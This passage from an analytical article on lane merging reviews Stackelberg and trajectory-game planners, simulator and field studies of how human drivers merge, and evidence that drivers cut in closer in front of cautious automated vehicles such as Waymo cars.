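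The evidence for this growth is weaker than the evidence for the dilemma counts. The simulated vehicles copy whoever has the higher payoff, so the result depends on payoff levels, which cannot be inferred from choices. Chung and colleagues had no recordings of two automated vehicles interacting, so they assumed that an automated vehicle's payoffs are the same whether it meets a person or another machine. Real drivers at a merge cannot see how well their neighbours have done, and rarely meet them again. A fleet's software does not evolve by imitation on the road either, because its developers decide how it drives. Each simulated vehicle also treats everyone alike, so simulated human drivers cannot learn to press on only against automated vehicles, as real drivers might.

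## Leaders, followers and continuous negotiation

In the previous section's payoff table, both drivers choose at the same moment, but on a road one usually acts first. A merging driver with two wheels over the line has made a choice that the mainline driver can see and has to respond to. Game theorists model this with a Stackelberg equilibrium, named after the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, who studied firms that set their output in turn. The leader commits to an action, and the follower picks the best response to it. The leader can work out that response in advance, so if *r*(*a*) is the follower's best response to action *a*, the leader chooses the *a* that maximises *u*(*a*, *r*(*a*)), where *u* is the leader's payoff.

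Suppose the merging driver leads. The mainline driver will yield if the merging driver merges and keep speed if the merging driver waits. The merging driver loses nothing by merging and 4 seconds by waiting, and so merges. The two drivers lose 2 seconds in total.

Now suppose the mainline driver leads. They lose 2 seconds by yielding and nothing by keeping speed, because the merging driver will then wait. So the mainline driver keeps speed, and the total loss is 4 seconds.

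These outcomes are the two pure Nash equilibria of the table. Commitment selects one of them, much as a right-of-way rule does, but gives the advantage to whoever commits first. Leading instead of following saves the merging driver 4 seconds and the mainline driver 2, so both prefer to lead.

### Who leads on a real road

A commitment works only if the other driver can see it and believes it. A turn signal is easy to see, but a driver can cancel it without consequence. A merging driver who is already halfway across the line at speed is more credible because few alternatives remain, and a mainline driver who has closed up on the vehicle ahead has removed the gap. Traffic law generally makes the mainline driver the leader, but a merging driver half a length in front may take that role anyway.

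Zhang and colleagues note that an automated vehicle can switch between the leader and follower roles during a merge. Most planners based on Stackelberg games still make the automated vehicle the leader, often without a clear reason.

If both drivers believe they are leading, neither gives way, and if both believe they are following, the gap goes unused. Software that treats its own vehicle as the leader therefore relies on the other driver to yield. By the break-even probabilities of the mixed equilibrium, leading is better on average than following for a merging vehicle only if the mainline driver yields more than 60% of the time, and for a mainline vehicle only if the merging driver waits more than 80% of the time.

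A merging driver also has more than one possible opponent. *A Stackelberg Game Theoretic Model of Lane-Merging* (Yoo and Langari, 2020) models the merging vehicle as playing two games in parallel. In the first, it uses current positions and speeds to decide whether to merge now against the nearest competitor. In the second, it uses predicted positions to decide whether to speed up for a gap further ahead or slow down for one behind, which determines its next competitor. The payoffs depend on each driver's aggressiveness, a number from 0 to 1. In the paper's simulations, the disturbance to mainline traffic depended on the aggressiveness of both drivers.

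### Games over whole trajectories

A choice between merging and waiting leaves out how the vehicle does it: how early it speeds up, how far it edges towards the line, and whether it turns back halfway. In a trajectory game, each vehicle's action is its whole path over the next few seconds. Vehicle *i* picks an acceleration and a steering angle for every time step *t* up to a horizon *T*, and the equations of motion turn these into positions and speeds. Its cost adds up over the horizon. The main terms in Zhang and colleagues' version are

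*J*ᵢ = Σₜ [ *w*₁(*v*ₜ − *v*\*)² + *w*₂((*a*ₜ − *a*ₜ₋₁)/Δ*t*)² + *w*₃(*y*ₜ − *y*\*)² ].

The first term penalises departures from the desired speed *v*\*. The second penalises jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, which passengers feel as discomfort. The third penalises sideways distance from the lane the vehicle wants to be in, which creates an incentive for the merging vehicle to change lanes. The weights *w* set how much each term counts.

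The two vehicles are linked by the need to avoid a collision, which this formula leaves out. The distance between them must stay above some minimum at every step. Modellers either add a heavy penalty to both costs when the vehicles come too close or impose the minimum distance as a constraint. The constraint is shared, because whether one vehicle's path is permissible depends on the other's path. A pair of paths is a *generalised* Nash equilibrium when each has the lowest cost of all the paths that the other permits.

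Such games have two kinds of solution. In an open-loop solution, each vehicle fixes its sequence of accelerations and steering angles at the start, taking the other's sequence as given. In a feedback solution, each vehicle has a rule that gives an action for every situation, and takes the other's rule as given. The difference matters when a merging vehicle edges towards the line. In an open-loop solution this gains nothing, because the mainline vehicle's path is already fixed. In a feedback solution, the mainline vehicle's rule may be to slow down when another vehicle edges in, and the merging vehicle can count on that. Feedback solutions are closer to real driving but much harder to compute, since the rules must cover every state. A common compromise is to re-solve the open-loop game several times a second.

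One simple way to solve an open-loop game is iterated best response:

1. Guess a path for each vehicle.
2. Hold the mainline vehicle's path fixed and improve the merging vehicle's path until it is as cheap as possible.
3. Hold the merging vehicle's new path fixed and do the same for the mainline vehicle.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until neither path changes.

An invented example shows how much the answer depends on the starting point. Suppose that if neither vehicle adjusted its speed, the mainline vehicle would reach the merge point one second before the merging vehicle, but they need to arrive at least two seconds apart. The mainline vehicle is already at the speed limit, so it can delay its arrival but not arrive earlier. Each vehicle's penalty is the square of the number of seconds by which it shifts its arrival. The total penalty is lowest if the merging vehicle delays its arrival by one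 second and goes second.

| Starting guess for the merging vehicle | Vehicle that updates first | Merging vehicle arrives | Mainline vehicle arrives | Costs (merging, mainline) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second early, going first | Merging | 3 seconds early | On time | 9, 0 |
| 1 second early, going first | Mainline | 1 second early | 2 seconds late | 1, 4 |
| 1 second late, going second | Either | 1 second late | On time | 1, 0 |

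The procedure stops in all three cases, but only the last has the lowest total cost. The first is a *local* equilibrium, in which no small change helps either vehicle, but the merging vehicle could cut its cost from 9 to 1 by going second. A solver that improves a path in small steps cannot find this change, because every arrival time in between is too close to the mainline vehicle's. The permissible pairs of paths fall into two separate sets, one in which the merging vehicle goes first and one in which the mainline vehicle does, and the solver stays in the set where it started. The initial guess therefore determines who goes first, instead of the game.

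The first two rows also differ in which vehicle shifts more. The vehicle that updates first takes on more of the shift because the other's path is already fixed when it updates. In a Stackelberg game, by contrast, the vehicle that commits first has the advantage.

Iterated best response may never converge. If the drivers start at "merge" and "keep speed" in the payoff table and both reconsider at once, the merging driver switches to waiting and the mainline driver to yielding. Each then sees that the other has given way, so they both switch back. They alternate forever between a conflict and an empty gap.

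Faster methods have the same weakness. One of them, iLQGame, repeatedly replaces the game with a simpler one that has linear dynamics and quadratic costs, solves it, and uses the solution as its next guess. Zhang and colleagues point out that such methods can settle on an undesirable solution if the first guess is far from a good one.

### A planner that chooses a gap and hedges

*An Efficient Game-Theoretic Planner for Automated Lane Merging with Multi-Modal Behavior Understanding* (Zhang, Han and Grammatico, 2023) avoids this problem by replacing the trajectory game with a table small enough for a computer to check every cell. The 2025 version adds a second stage that hedges against the other driver's response.

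The automated vehicle chooses among three gaps: its current place in its own lane and the gaps in front of and behind the nearest mainline vehicle. It can keep its lane, change lanes, or probe by driving along a line between the two lanes to see how other vehicles react. The planner plans five seconds ahead and allows a new decision every second. It builds a tree of possible decision sequences and prunes those that no normal driver would follow, such as starting to move into one gap and then switching to the other.

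The second player is the whole group of surrounding vehicles, which can assert itself or yield. For each gap, only one of these vehicles interacts with the automated vehicle, and the others follow the vehicle ahead. For each pair of actions, the planner simulates every vehicle's movements and adds up the costs to fill one cell of the table.

The simulated mainline drivers follow the intelligent driver model, a standard formula that sets a driver's acceleration from speed and the distance to the vehicle ahead. Zhang and colleagues alter it so that drivers also react to a vehicle that is still merging. They treat that vehicle as already in the lane but further ahead, multiplying the real distance ahead by β^(2*d*/*w*), where *d* is the sideways distance and *w* is the lane width. With β = 2, a vehicle 10 metres ahead and a full lane width to the side counts as 40 metres ahead. Once it straddles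 the line, it counts as 20 metres ahead, and the mainline driver starts to ease off. A larger β describes a driver less willing to yield.

The planner then lists the pure-strategy Nash equilibria. If there are several, it chooses the one with the lowest total cost. If there are none, it uses the Stackelberg equilibrium in which the automated vehicle follows.

The other drivers' costs are unknown, so the planner estimates the probability of each of their actions and updates it from their movements by Bayes' rule. It multiplies the group's cost for each action by one minus that action's probability, which lowers the cost of likely actions. This rule of thumb can go wrong, as the payoff table in the previous section shows. Let *b* be the probability that the mainline driver will keep speed. Against a merging vehicle, that driver's adjusted cost is 2*b* for yielding and 10(1 − *b*) for keeping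 speed. "Merge and yield" therefore remains an equilibrium until *b* exceeds about 83%, and until then it has the lowest total cost, so the rule selects it. A merging driver who minimized expected cost would wait once *b* passed 40%. These percentages do not carry over to the planner, whose costs come from simulated movements, but choosing an equilibrium for its low total cost will tend to overestimate other drivers' willingness to yield.

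The second stage guards against this. Model predictive control plans a few seconds ahead, carries out only the first instant of the plan, then plans again. Branch model predictive control plans a tree of movements instead of a single path. Each branch is planned for one way the other driver might play, such as a Nash or a Stackelberg equilibrium, and has a probability. The trunk, which comes before the other driver's choice is clear, has to suit every branch. If it is unclear whether the driver alongside will yield, the vehicle might move up to the line at a speed that still allows it to complete the merge or drop back. To save computing time, the tree branches only once, and the planner treats the other driver's intention as known from then on. Planning takes about 12 milliseconds on a laptop.

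Zhang and colleagues tested the planner on 100 four-second on-ramp scenes from INTERACTION, a public set of recorded traffic. They ran each scene twice, once with the surrounding vehicles replaying their recorded paths regardless of what the automated vehicle did, and once with them reacting according to the intelligent driver model.

| Planner | Collisions, replayed traffic | Collisions, reacting traffic | Sideways distance left to target lane, replayed / reacting (m) |
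|---|---|---|---|
| Gap table with hedging | 0 | 0 | 1.21 / 1.09 |
| Gap table, Nash equilibrium only | 0 | 0 | 1.20 / 1.07 |
| Stackelberg equilibrium only | 1 | 0 | 1.13 / 0.97 |
| Assumes that others always yield | 1 | 0 | 1.13 / 0.96 |
| Game over sampled trajectories | 6 | 2 | 0.78 / 0.55 |
| iLQGame | 5 | 1 | 0.92 / 0.60 |

The clearest difference is that the last two planners, which choose among trajectories, moved across faster and hit more vehicles than the planners that choose among a few meaningful decisions. One collision in 100 scenes is too few to show that Stackelberg play is worse than Nash play, and the absence of collisions in 100 short scenes is weak evidence of safety on a road.

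Hedging gave a wider safety margin than the Nash version in most scenes, though neither had any collisions and hedging left the vehicle a centimetre or two further from its target lane. In one scene, a mainline vehicle slowed for a second and then sped up again. The planner that assumed others would yield hit it. The other two planners abandoned the merge, and the smallest time to collision was 4.1 seconds with hedging and 2.5 seconds without.

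Scarì, Siebinga and Zgonnikov (2025), in *Towards Human-Centric Evaluation of Interaction-Aware Automated Vehicle Controllers*, object to testing planners against either replayed or simulated traffic. Replayed vehicles cannot react, so the test leaves out the interaction that the planner is designed to handle. Simulated drivers react, but simple driver models are known to misrepresent people. The second objection is fairly strong here, because the planner predicts other vehicles with a modified version of the intelligent driver model and the reacting traffic runs on the standard version.

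### Estimating the other driver's style

A planner that hedges still has to guess what kind of driver it faces. *An Evolutionary Game-Theoretic Merging Decision-Making Considering Social Acceptance for Autonomous Driving* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes an automated vehicle that finds out by testing the other driver. Each mainline driver has a style, a number between 0 and 1 that sets the weight on saving time, with the remaining weight on comfort. The model adds a penalty if both vehicles press on or both hold back.

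The estimate starts at 0.5, the middle of the possible range. The planner solves the game with that value, and the automated vehicle acts on the solution, for example by accelerating towards a gap. The solution also predicts whether the mainline driver will yield or speed up. If the planner predicted yielding but the driver sped up, it raises the lower end of the range, which increases the driver's estimated aggressiveness. If it predicted speeding up but the driver did not, it lowers the upper end. It then solves the game again with the new midpoint and repeats the process until the range is narrow.

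Liu and colleagues solve the game with replicator dynamics, a method from evolutionary biology in which an action becomes more probable as long as it does better than the alternative. The method assumes only that players gradually shift towards the action that does better, not that they calculate a best response. The problem of multiple equilibria remains, because replicator dynamics applied to the payoff table has two stable end points, "merge and yield" and "wait and keep", and the starting probabilities determine which one it reaches.

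In the simulated tests, five mainline vehicles travelled at 10 metres a second, and Liu and colleagues varied how closely they followed one another. When the driver beside the ramp preferred a short headway, averaging 1 second, the automated vehicle accelerated about 2 seconds into the run, and the driver sped up half a second later to shut it out. The automated vehicle then raised its estimate of that driver's aggressiveness and merged in front of a more conservative driver further back. When the driver beside the ramp preferred a headway of about 2 seconds, the automated vehicle merged in front of that driver. When all five drivers were aggressive, it kept slowing down before it merged. There were no collisions in 100 runs of the first scenario, and the mainline vehicle that started nearest the merge point finished at 9.12 metres a second, compared with 8.75 under a Nash planner and 8.41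 under a Stackelberg planner. That speed is a poor measure of the delay a merge causes, because a merge mostly slows the vehicles behind it.

The simulated drivers suit the method, since each has a fixed style and reacts only to traffic. Liu and colleagues assume that real drivers' styles are fixed too. But a person who speeds up beside a ramp may be catching up with the vehicle ahead, or may not have noticed the merging vehicle, and the method would count either as aggression. The test also burdens the other driver, because the automated vehicle learns about them by threatening to take the gap.

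### How people merge in a simulator

All these planners model other drivers as minimising a cost, and most of the trajectory methods assume they do so continuously. Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink (2023), in *Merging in a Coupled Driving Simulator*, examined whether people drive this way. Recorded traffic is poorly suited to the question because researchers have to reconstruct speed and acceleration from the positions cameras record, and they cannot control how an encounter begins.

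Siebinga and colleagues tested nine pairs of participants, who sat in the same room but could not see each other and wore noise-cancelling headphones. Each participant saw a top-down view of two roads joining and used pedals to control one vehicle's speed. They could not steer, and neither driver had right of way. The vehicles emerged from tunnels at set speeds, 50 metres before the merge point, and both drivers took control at the same moment. They were told to keep their initial speed but avoid a collision, and had to wait 20 seconds if they collided. The 11 starting conditions combined small differences in speed with small differences in how far ahead one vehicle would be at the merge point. In every condition, the vehicles would have collided if neither driver had acted. Each pair drove each condition 10 times, and 28 of the 990 trials ended in a collision.

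Starting positions and speeds largely determined who went first. In five of the 11 conditions, the same side went first in every collision-free trial across all pairs, and in a sixth there was one exception. In four more, one side went first in a large majority of trials. Only the condition with equal starting positions and speeds was close to an even split. In a regression fitted to all the trials, each extra metre of projected lead at the merge point roughly tripled a driver's odds of going first. The faster driver was less likely to go first than a slower one with the same projected lead, mainly because the faster vehicle usually started further back.

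In most trials, one driver's first move was to speed up and the other's was to slow down, so they seem to have agreed on the order before they began to negotiate. The starting position apparently acts like a priority rule in the payoff table, since both drivers can tell from it which equilibrium to play. In Kang and Rakha's fitted game, too, drivers competed only within a narrow range of speed differences. Siebinga and colleagues conclude that differences between individual drivers affect the order only in the few situations where neither driver has a clear advantage, and they warn against inferring from the order of a recorded merge that a driver was courteous or rude.

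The drivers' speeds formed triangles when plotted over time. Drivers held the pedal at one level and then changed abruptly to another, so acceleration was roughly constant between changes. A driver who continuously minimised the squared gap between actual and desired speed would produce smooth curves. Siebinga and colleagues infer that drivers settle on a plan that is good enough and keep it until it no longer is, which the economist Herbert Simon called satisficing.

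This evidence counts against the quadratic costs in most trajectory games, but it does not rule out optimisation. If each change of pedal takes attention, an optimising driver who considered that effort might act in bursts. The setting was also artificial, since a top-down view makes speeds easier to judge than they are through a windscreen, and the steering wheel vibrated when drivers strayed from their initial speed. Every participant met the same partner 110 times, so each pair had time to develop its own habits, but such habits would not explain why all nine pairs settled on the same order in so many conditions.

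### A model based on risk

In *Modelling communication-enabled traffic interactions*, Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink (2023) propose an alternative to game models of merging, which they say assume rational players, leave no room for communication, and usually offer only a few discrete actions. Most merging games do leave out communication, but game theory has a large literature on signalling. In the proposed framework, a driver has a plan for the next few seconds and a belief about where the other vehicle will be, and changes the plan only when it looks too risky given that belief.

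Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink (2024), in *A model of dyadic merging interactions explains human drivers’ behavior*, built a full model on this idea and compared it with the simulator data. It works in four steps:

1. The driver plans a path that keeps close to the desired speed without hard acceleration or braking.
2. The driver watches the other vehicle's position, speed and acceleration, which serve as a form of communication, and forms a probability distribution for its position at several future moments. Erratic movement widens the distribution.
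3. The driver's perceived risk is the probability that the two vehicles will overlap, given the plan and the belief.
4. If the risk rises above an upper threshold, the driver replans to bring it down. If it stays below a lower threshold for long enough, the driver replans to return to normal driving.

Each driver has personal thresholds. A driver with a high upper threshold continues as before while the other, who feels uneasy sooner, brakes or speeds up. In one pair the fitted upper thresholds were 0.74 and 0.52, and the driver with the higher one did little to resolve the conflicts. A further adjustment, the same for all drivers, gives the driver behind more reason to act. In the 2023 version, a driver who replans starts from the old plan and changes strategy, for example from braking to accelerating, only if no adjustment of the old plan works.

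Siebinga and colleagues simulated the same 990 trials. The simulated speeds had the same triangular shape as the human ones, and 29 trials ended in a collision, compared with 28 among the human drivers. The average gap at the merge point was 4.8 metres in the simulation and 4.5 in the experiment. The model also reproduced the effect of position on who went first, but its effect of speed was weaker than in the experiment. Its worst errors were misunderstandings between simulated drivers, such as in one condition where a driver came to a complete stop in two of ten trials after both vehicles had braked. No participant did this.

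The good fit is weaker evidence than it seems, because Siebinga and colleagues chose the thresholds to match the same trials they used to judge the model, and set ten other parameters by hand. They did not fit a merging game to the same data for comparison. Drivers in the model still optimise, since each plan minimises a cost subject to a limit on risk. Unlike drivers in the trajectory games, they do so only occasionally, and they predict each other's positions without working out each other's motives.

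Mohammad, Mooi and Zgonnikov (2026), in *General-purpose LLMs as Models of Human Driver Behavior*, tested two language models from 2025 on the same task. Both drove in bursts, as people do, but did not reproduce the effect of relative speed. OpenAI's o3 never collided and left gaps more than twice as large as people did, while Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro collided in a quarter of its trials.

### What a game can still predict

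A defender of game models can answer that they were never meant to describe how drivers think. Kita's game predicts the likely order of the vehicles from their positions and speeds, and Siebinga and colleagues acknowledge that their results agree with it on this point. Drivers could reach an equilibrium through habit, imitation or a shared sense of who is in front, without calculating payoffs.

The defence is reasonable for the order in which vehicles merge, but weaker for how they behave until then. Suppose an automated vehicle's software expects the mainline driver to adjust continuously, and checks ten times a second for signs of yielding. A driver who holds the pedal still for a second before deciding will appear to have refused. The vehicle may then drop back just as the driver starts to make room. A model that includes pauses is more useful for moment-to-moment control, and Siebinga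 and colleagues advise caution in using game models to predict human drivers. They see more promise in using games for planning between vehicles that can exchange messages and behave as the theory assumes.

The regression fitted to the simulator trials predicts the order of the vehicles without a game, using only the projected lead and the difference in speed. A game is more useful for predicting what would happen if conditions changed, for instance if the ramp were shorter, the priority rule were different, or one of the vehicles were known to yield more often. A regression on past merges does not cover these cases, but a game can model them with different payoffs. The resulting predictions are only as good as the payoffs, which researchers infer from merges under the old conditions.

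## How human drivers treat vehicles that always yield

A merging driver can rarely be sure that the mainline vehicle will yield, and that doubt stops many drivers from forcing their way in. Automated vehicles could remove the doubt if their software always brakes to avoid a collision and other drivers know this. Those drivers could then merge in front of an automated vehicle whenever they wanted.

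### The argument, from crosswalks to ramps

*Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (Millard-Ball, 2018) uses game theory to analyze how pedestrians crossing a street interact with self-driving cars. *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* (Millard-Ball, 2016) describes the encounter between a car and a pedestrian at a crosswalk as a game of Chicken. Today the pedestrian nearly always yields, even with the right of way, because the pedestrian has far more to lose in a collision and the driver might be drunk or distracted. An automated car is neither, so a pedestrian can step out and expect it to stop.

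Applied to a merge, the argument needs five premises:

1. The automated vehicle will brake rather than hit a vehicle that enters its path, whatever delay this causes.
2. The other driver leaves it enough room to brake.
3. Other drivers know that it will brake.
4. They can tell an automated vehicle from a human-driven one.
5. They gain by going first, and neither the law nor good manners holds them back.

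If all five conditions hold, human drivers take the gap every time. Millard-Ball therefore expects automated cars to be slow in dense city centres. He also expects them to cut in front of one another, because the other car can be relied on to brake.

Some of the premises are weaker on a motorway than at a crosswalk. A pedestrian on a crosswalk often has the right of way, while a merging driver usually does not. The contrast between human drivers and automated vehicles is also smaller, because a human driver who sees a car coming across will normally brake too, only less reliably. By Chung and colleagues' rough measure, Waymo cars gave way to lane changers only somewhat more often than human drivers did, which doesn't suggest that automated vehicles always yield and human drivers never do.

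### A vehicle certain to yield in the payoff table

In the payoff table, a merging driver who faces a mainline vehicle certain to yield goes every time, and the mainline vehicle loses 2 seconds each time. It would lose half as much on average if the two took turns, and nothing if the driver respected its priority. "Merge and yield" is also the social optimum, so between these two cars, exploiting the automated vehicle is unfair to its passengers but wastes no time overall.

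The merging driver gains the advantage only by moving first, when the automated vehicle can see the move and still has time to respond. The vehicle's caution is not enough by itself. If its penalty for a conflict were 1,000 seconds instead of 10, "wait and keep" would still be an equilibrium, because the larger penalty would not change either side's reasons for sticking to it. The argument therefore relies on the leader-follower version of the game, with the human driver always leading. Where drivers follow a priority rule out of habit, a very cautious vehicle could go unexploited for a long time.

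A vehicle that is certain to yield attracts lane changes that lose more time than they save, because drivers move in even when they have little to gain. Suppose a driver in the next lane would save 1 second by moving in front of an automated mainline vehicle. If that vehicle yields with probability *q*, the driver loses 10(1 − *q*) seconds on average by moving in, which is less than the 1 second saved only when *q* is above 90%. If yielding is certain, the driver gains 1 second, but the automated vehicle loses 2, and any vehicles following closely behind it lose time as well.

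### A field test with a disguised car

Soni, Reddy and colleagues (2022), in *Behavioral adaptations of human drivers interacting with automated vehicles*, tested whether drivers accept smaller gaps in front of a car they believe to be automated. On a quiet, straight road near Rozenburg in the Netherlands, 18 men in their own cars repeatedly met a Toyota Prius. In some runs the Prius had a fake laser scanner on its roof and a "Self-driving" sticker on its side, and its driver held the bottom of the steering wheel, where his hands were hard to see. In the others it looked like an ordinary car. The same professional drove it in the same way throughout, so any difference in the participants' behaviour should reflect what they believed about the car.

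At the start of each run, the participant waited beside the road while the Prius approached at 40 km/h. The participant lowered a hand at the last moment when they would still have pulled out in front of it. The time the Prius then took to reach them is the *critical gap*, the smallest gap the driver would accept. The participant let the Prius pass, followed it for about a kilometre, and usually overtook it when it slowed down.

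Each participant made three runs with the ordinary-looking car and six with the supposedly automated one. Critical gaps were significantly smaller in front of the "automated" car. Before the last three of these six runs, nine participants read that the car avoided risks and drove very safely, and eight read that it could not always detect its surroundings. The reassured group's average critical gap fell from 8.82 seconds to 7.59, while the warned group's hardly changed, from 6.72 to 6.54. The reassured drivers also cut back in more closely after overtaking, with an average headway of 1.3 seconds, compared with 1.7 in the runs without a note.

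Participants followed the Prius at about the same distance whether or not it appeared to be automated. Soni and colleagues point out that behaviour changed only where the "automated" car would be behind the participant and have to brake. The exploitation argument predicts this pattern, which is the most persuasive feature of the experiment.

The experiment has serious limits. Lowering a hand too late has no consequences, while pulling out too late can cause a crash, so the gesture may not match what the same drivers would do in traffic. Twelve of the 18 participants worked in science, technology or engineering. Participants saw pictures of both versions of the car beforehand, which may have hinted at the experiment's purpose. They also said they felt safe because a person sat at the wheel. The evidence for the reassuring note's effect comes from only nine people, who started with much longer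 critical gaps than the warned group and so had more room to shorten them.

### Cut-ins in front of Waymo cars

Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles*, looked for the same behaviour in real traffic. A cut-in is a lane change into the space just ahead of another vehicle. They searched 25,906 nine-second recordings made by Waymo cars on highways and main roads, and found 706 cut-ins in front of the Waymo car and 3,172 in front of a human-driven vehicle within 75 metres of the Waymo car. For each cut-in, they measured the clearance between the rear bumper of the car cutting in and the front bumper of the vehicle behind as the car crossed into the lane. This clearance is only the rear part of the gap the car enters.

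| | In front of the Waymo car | In front of a human driver |
|---|---|---|
| Cut-ins | 706 | 3,172 |
| Median clearance | 7.58 m | 9.57 m |
| Clearance under 5 m | 9.1% | 14.4% |
| Clearance of 5 to 10 m | 58.9% | 37.4% |
| Clearance of 10 m or more | 32.0% | 48.2% |
| Median speed of the car cutting in | 51.7 km/h | 37.7 km/h |
| Median speed advantage over the vehicle behind | 6.9 km/h | 3.8 km/h |

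The 2-metre difference in median clearance is very unlikely to be chance. Speed alone does not explain it, because it persists among cut-ins where the vehicle behind was travelling at 40 to 65 km/h, with medians of 7.51 metres in front of the Waymo car and 9.25 metres in the other group. The difference is larger when measured in time, at roughly 0.6 seconds against 1.0, because traffic around the Waymo car was faster. The two groups still overlap a great deal. If one cut-in were picked at random from each group, the one in front of the Waymo car would have the smaller clearance about 57% of the time.

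Cut-ins with less than 5 metres of clearance were rarer in front of the Waymo car. This is some evidence against exploitation, because a driver who relied on the car to brake would have less reason to avoid them. Alhuraish and colleagues suggest that the car's reliable braking keeps such small clearances from lasting. That might explain some cases, but they measured clearance at the moment of entry, before most of the braking.

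In 91.4% of the cut-ins in front of the Waymo car, the car cutting in was travelling at least as fast as the Waymo car, so the clearance was steady or growing. At the median speed advantages, clearance grows by 1.9 metres a second in front of the Waymo car and by 1.1 in front of a human driver, so the 2-metre shortfall would disappear in two to three seconds if both vehicles held their speed. Alhuraish and colleagues treat the larger speed advantage as a higher closing speed and a sign that drivers expect the Waymo car to make room, but a driver who is pulling away can safely enter with less clearance, whoever is behind.

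Some cut-ins were riskier. In the study's detailed example, the driver braked after moving in, and the time to collision fell to 1.1 seconds. Usually, though, the Waymo car slowed only slightly, by a median of 2.4 km/h in the two seconds after a cut-in, compared with 1.4 km/h for human drivers.

The groups also come from different traffic conditions. Cut-ins in front of the Waymo car were concentrated at 60 to 100 km/h, while the others covered a broader range of urban speeds. The groups were matched on the speed of the vehicle behind, but not on road type, traffic density or the speed advantage of the car cutting in. Alhuraish and colleagues acknowledge that density may still differ, and that a Waymo car leaves more space ahead, which could affect where other drivers enter.

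The study cannot show whether drivers cut in front of Waymo cars more often than in front of human-driven cars, the question that matters most for traffic. It counts 4.5 times as many cut-ins in front of human drivers, but each recording contains one Waymo car and may contain many human-driven ones. The ratio can't show which kind drivers prefer to cut in front of without the number of each kind they could have chosen. The recordings also omit the gaps that drivers considered and rejected.

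Some of the measurements are doubtful too. The median lane change lasted 0.6 seconds, barely above the detector's minimum of 0.5, whereas the lane changes that Chung and colleagues extracted from Waymo recordings lasted about 4 seconds. Different definitions may explain part of the difference, since the 0.6 seconds is counted from when the car crosses into the new lane. The median *minimum* distance during the manoeuvre is 12.1 metres, which is larger than the median clearance at entry and should be impossible as the study defines the two measures. The comparison between the groups would still hold if an error affected both equally, but the exact figure of 2 metres deserves little weight.

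### Exploitation or a correct judgement of risk

Drivers might enter closer to an automated vehicle because they know it will yield. Alhuraish and colleagues also describe a more innocent possibility, that drivers sense it brakes smoothly and reliably and correctly conclude that a smaller gap in front of it is safe.

In the payoff table, both explanations make merging more attractive. A merging driver who loses *C* seconds in a conflict should go when *C*(1 − *q*) is less than the 4 seconds lost by waiting, where *q* is the probability that the other vehicle yields. Exploitation corresponds to a higher *q*, while the innocent explanation mainly corresponds to a lower *C*, because an attentive vehicle makes a conflict less dangerous. A count of accepted gaps therefore cannot distinguish the two explanations.

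Whether automated vehicles should be made less accommodating depends on why human drivers cut in front of them. If drivers are exploiting the vehicles, the change would discourage cut-ins that delay others. If drivers are responding to a real reduction in risk, the same change would remove the safety benefit, and drivers would keep their habits for a while.

Soni and colleagues' results fit either explanation, because participants read a reassuring note that the car both avoided risks and could accurately predict what others would do. Smaller critical gaps were associated with higher reported trust in the car, which somewhat favours the innocent explanation. However, participants did not report more trust in the "automated" car than in the ordinary one.

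*Incorporating Behavioral Adaptation of Human Drivers in Predicting Traffic Efficiency* (Reddy, Raju and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence that drivers respond to how automated vehicles drive, not just to their being labelled as automated. In a driving simulator, 95 people drove along a motorway and a regional road, then had to enter a main road from a stop sign. In some scenarios, half of the other vehicles were automated and painted yellow. These vehicles followed others at 3.5 seconds for one group of participants and at 1.5 seconds for another. At the junction, all vehicles had the same range of gaps between them, so any difference came from what participants had seen earlier in the drive.

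Participants who had driven among the 1.5-second vehicles were less willing to pull out in front of a yellow car than in front of a human-driven one, though the difference was not quite significant at the 5% level. In the same experiment, critical gaps were smallest in front of recognisable vehicles that kept a 3.5-second gap. People seem to have learned within minutes which automated vehicles would give way, and adjusted their driving. That supports the premise that other drivers know how the vehicle behaves, but it also implies that they would behave differently if its driving style changed.

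Together, the studies give reasonable evidence that drivers pull in somewhat closer in front of automated vehicles they recognise as cautious. They give little evidence that drivers do this to take advantage of the vehicles, or that the vehicles have to brake hard as a result.

### From single cut-ins to the capacity of a road

*The Impact of Cut-ins on Mixed-Autonomy Traffic Flow* (Song, 2026) models how widespread exploitation of automated vehicles would affect a whole road. The automated vehicles in the model are connected (CAVs), but they do not communicate. The model calculates the capacity lost to individual cut-ins in four steps.

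The first step is a Stackelberg game in which a human driver leads by deciding whether to cut in front of a vehicle in the next lane. The driver weighs the speed gained against the effort of the manoeuvre and a penalty for a dangerous approach, knowing that a CAV will brake and assuming that a human will hold speed. When Song solved the game numerically, the driver accepted clearances as small as 12 metres in front of a CAV but needed about 23 metres in front of a human. Song calls the range from 12 to 23 metres the "exploitation window".

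Next, the model calculates how often a driver meets a clearance that can be exploited. It assumes that clearances follow an exponential distribution, in which small ones are common and large ones increasingly rare. The share between a lower limit *a* and an upper limit *b* is then

*P* = exp(−λ*a*) − exp(−λ*b*), with λ = ρ/(1 − 5ρ),

where ρ is the density of traffic in vehicles per metre and 5 metres is the length of a vehicle.

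The third step turns this share into a friction term, ε. With *m* as the penetration rate, the simulation uses

ε = ε₀ + α*P* *m*(1 − *m*).

Here ε₀ is the friction from ordinary lane changes, and α sets how much disturbance each exploitative cut-in causes. The product *m*(1 − *m*) is the probability that, in a random pair of vehicles, the one cutting in has a human driver and the one behind is a CAV.

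Finally, Song adds the friction, ε, to a standard equation for traffic flow, in which speed is a function *V* of density ρ and flow is density times speed. In Song's version, which builds on earlier work by Wen-Long Jin, flow is ρ*V*((1 + ε)ρ), so drivers slow down as if density were higher by a fraction ε. If ε is 0.1, 30 vehicles per kilometre travel at the speed normally seen at 33. When ε is the same at every density, capacity is divided by 1 + ε.

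In Song's simulation of a 2-kilometre road with a weaving section, capacity fell 7%, from about 1,400 vehicles an hour with only human drivers to about 1,300 when connected and automated vehicles (CAVs) made up 50% of traffic. Capacity was lowest at a CAV share of about 45% and exceeded the all-human level only above 85%. In heavy traffic, the queue also reached the start of the road about 200 seconds sooner. Song concludes that a moderate number of cautious CAVs could make traffic worse before a large number makes it better.

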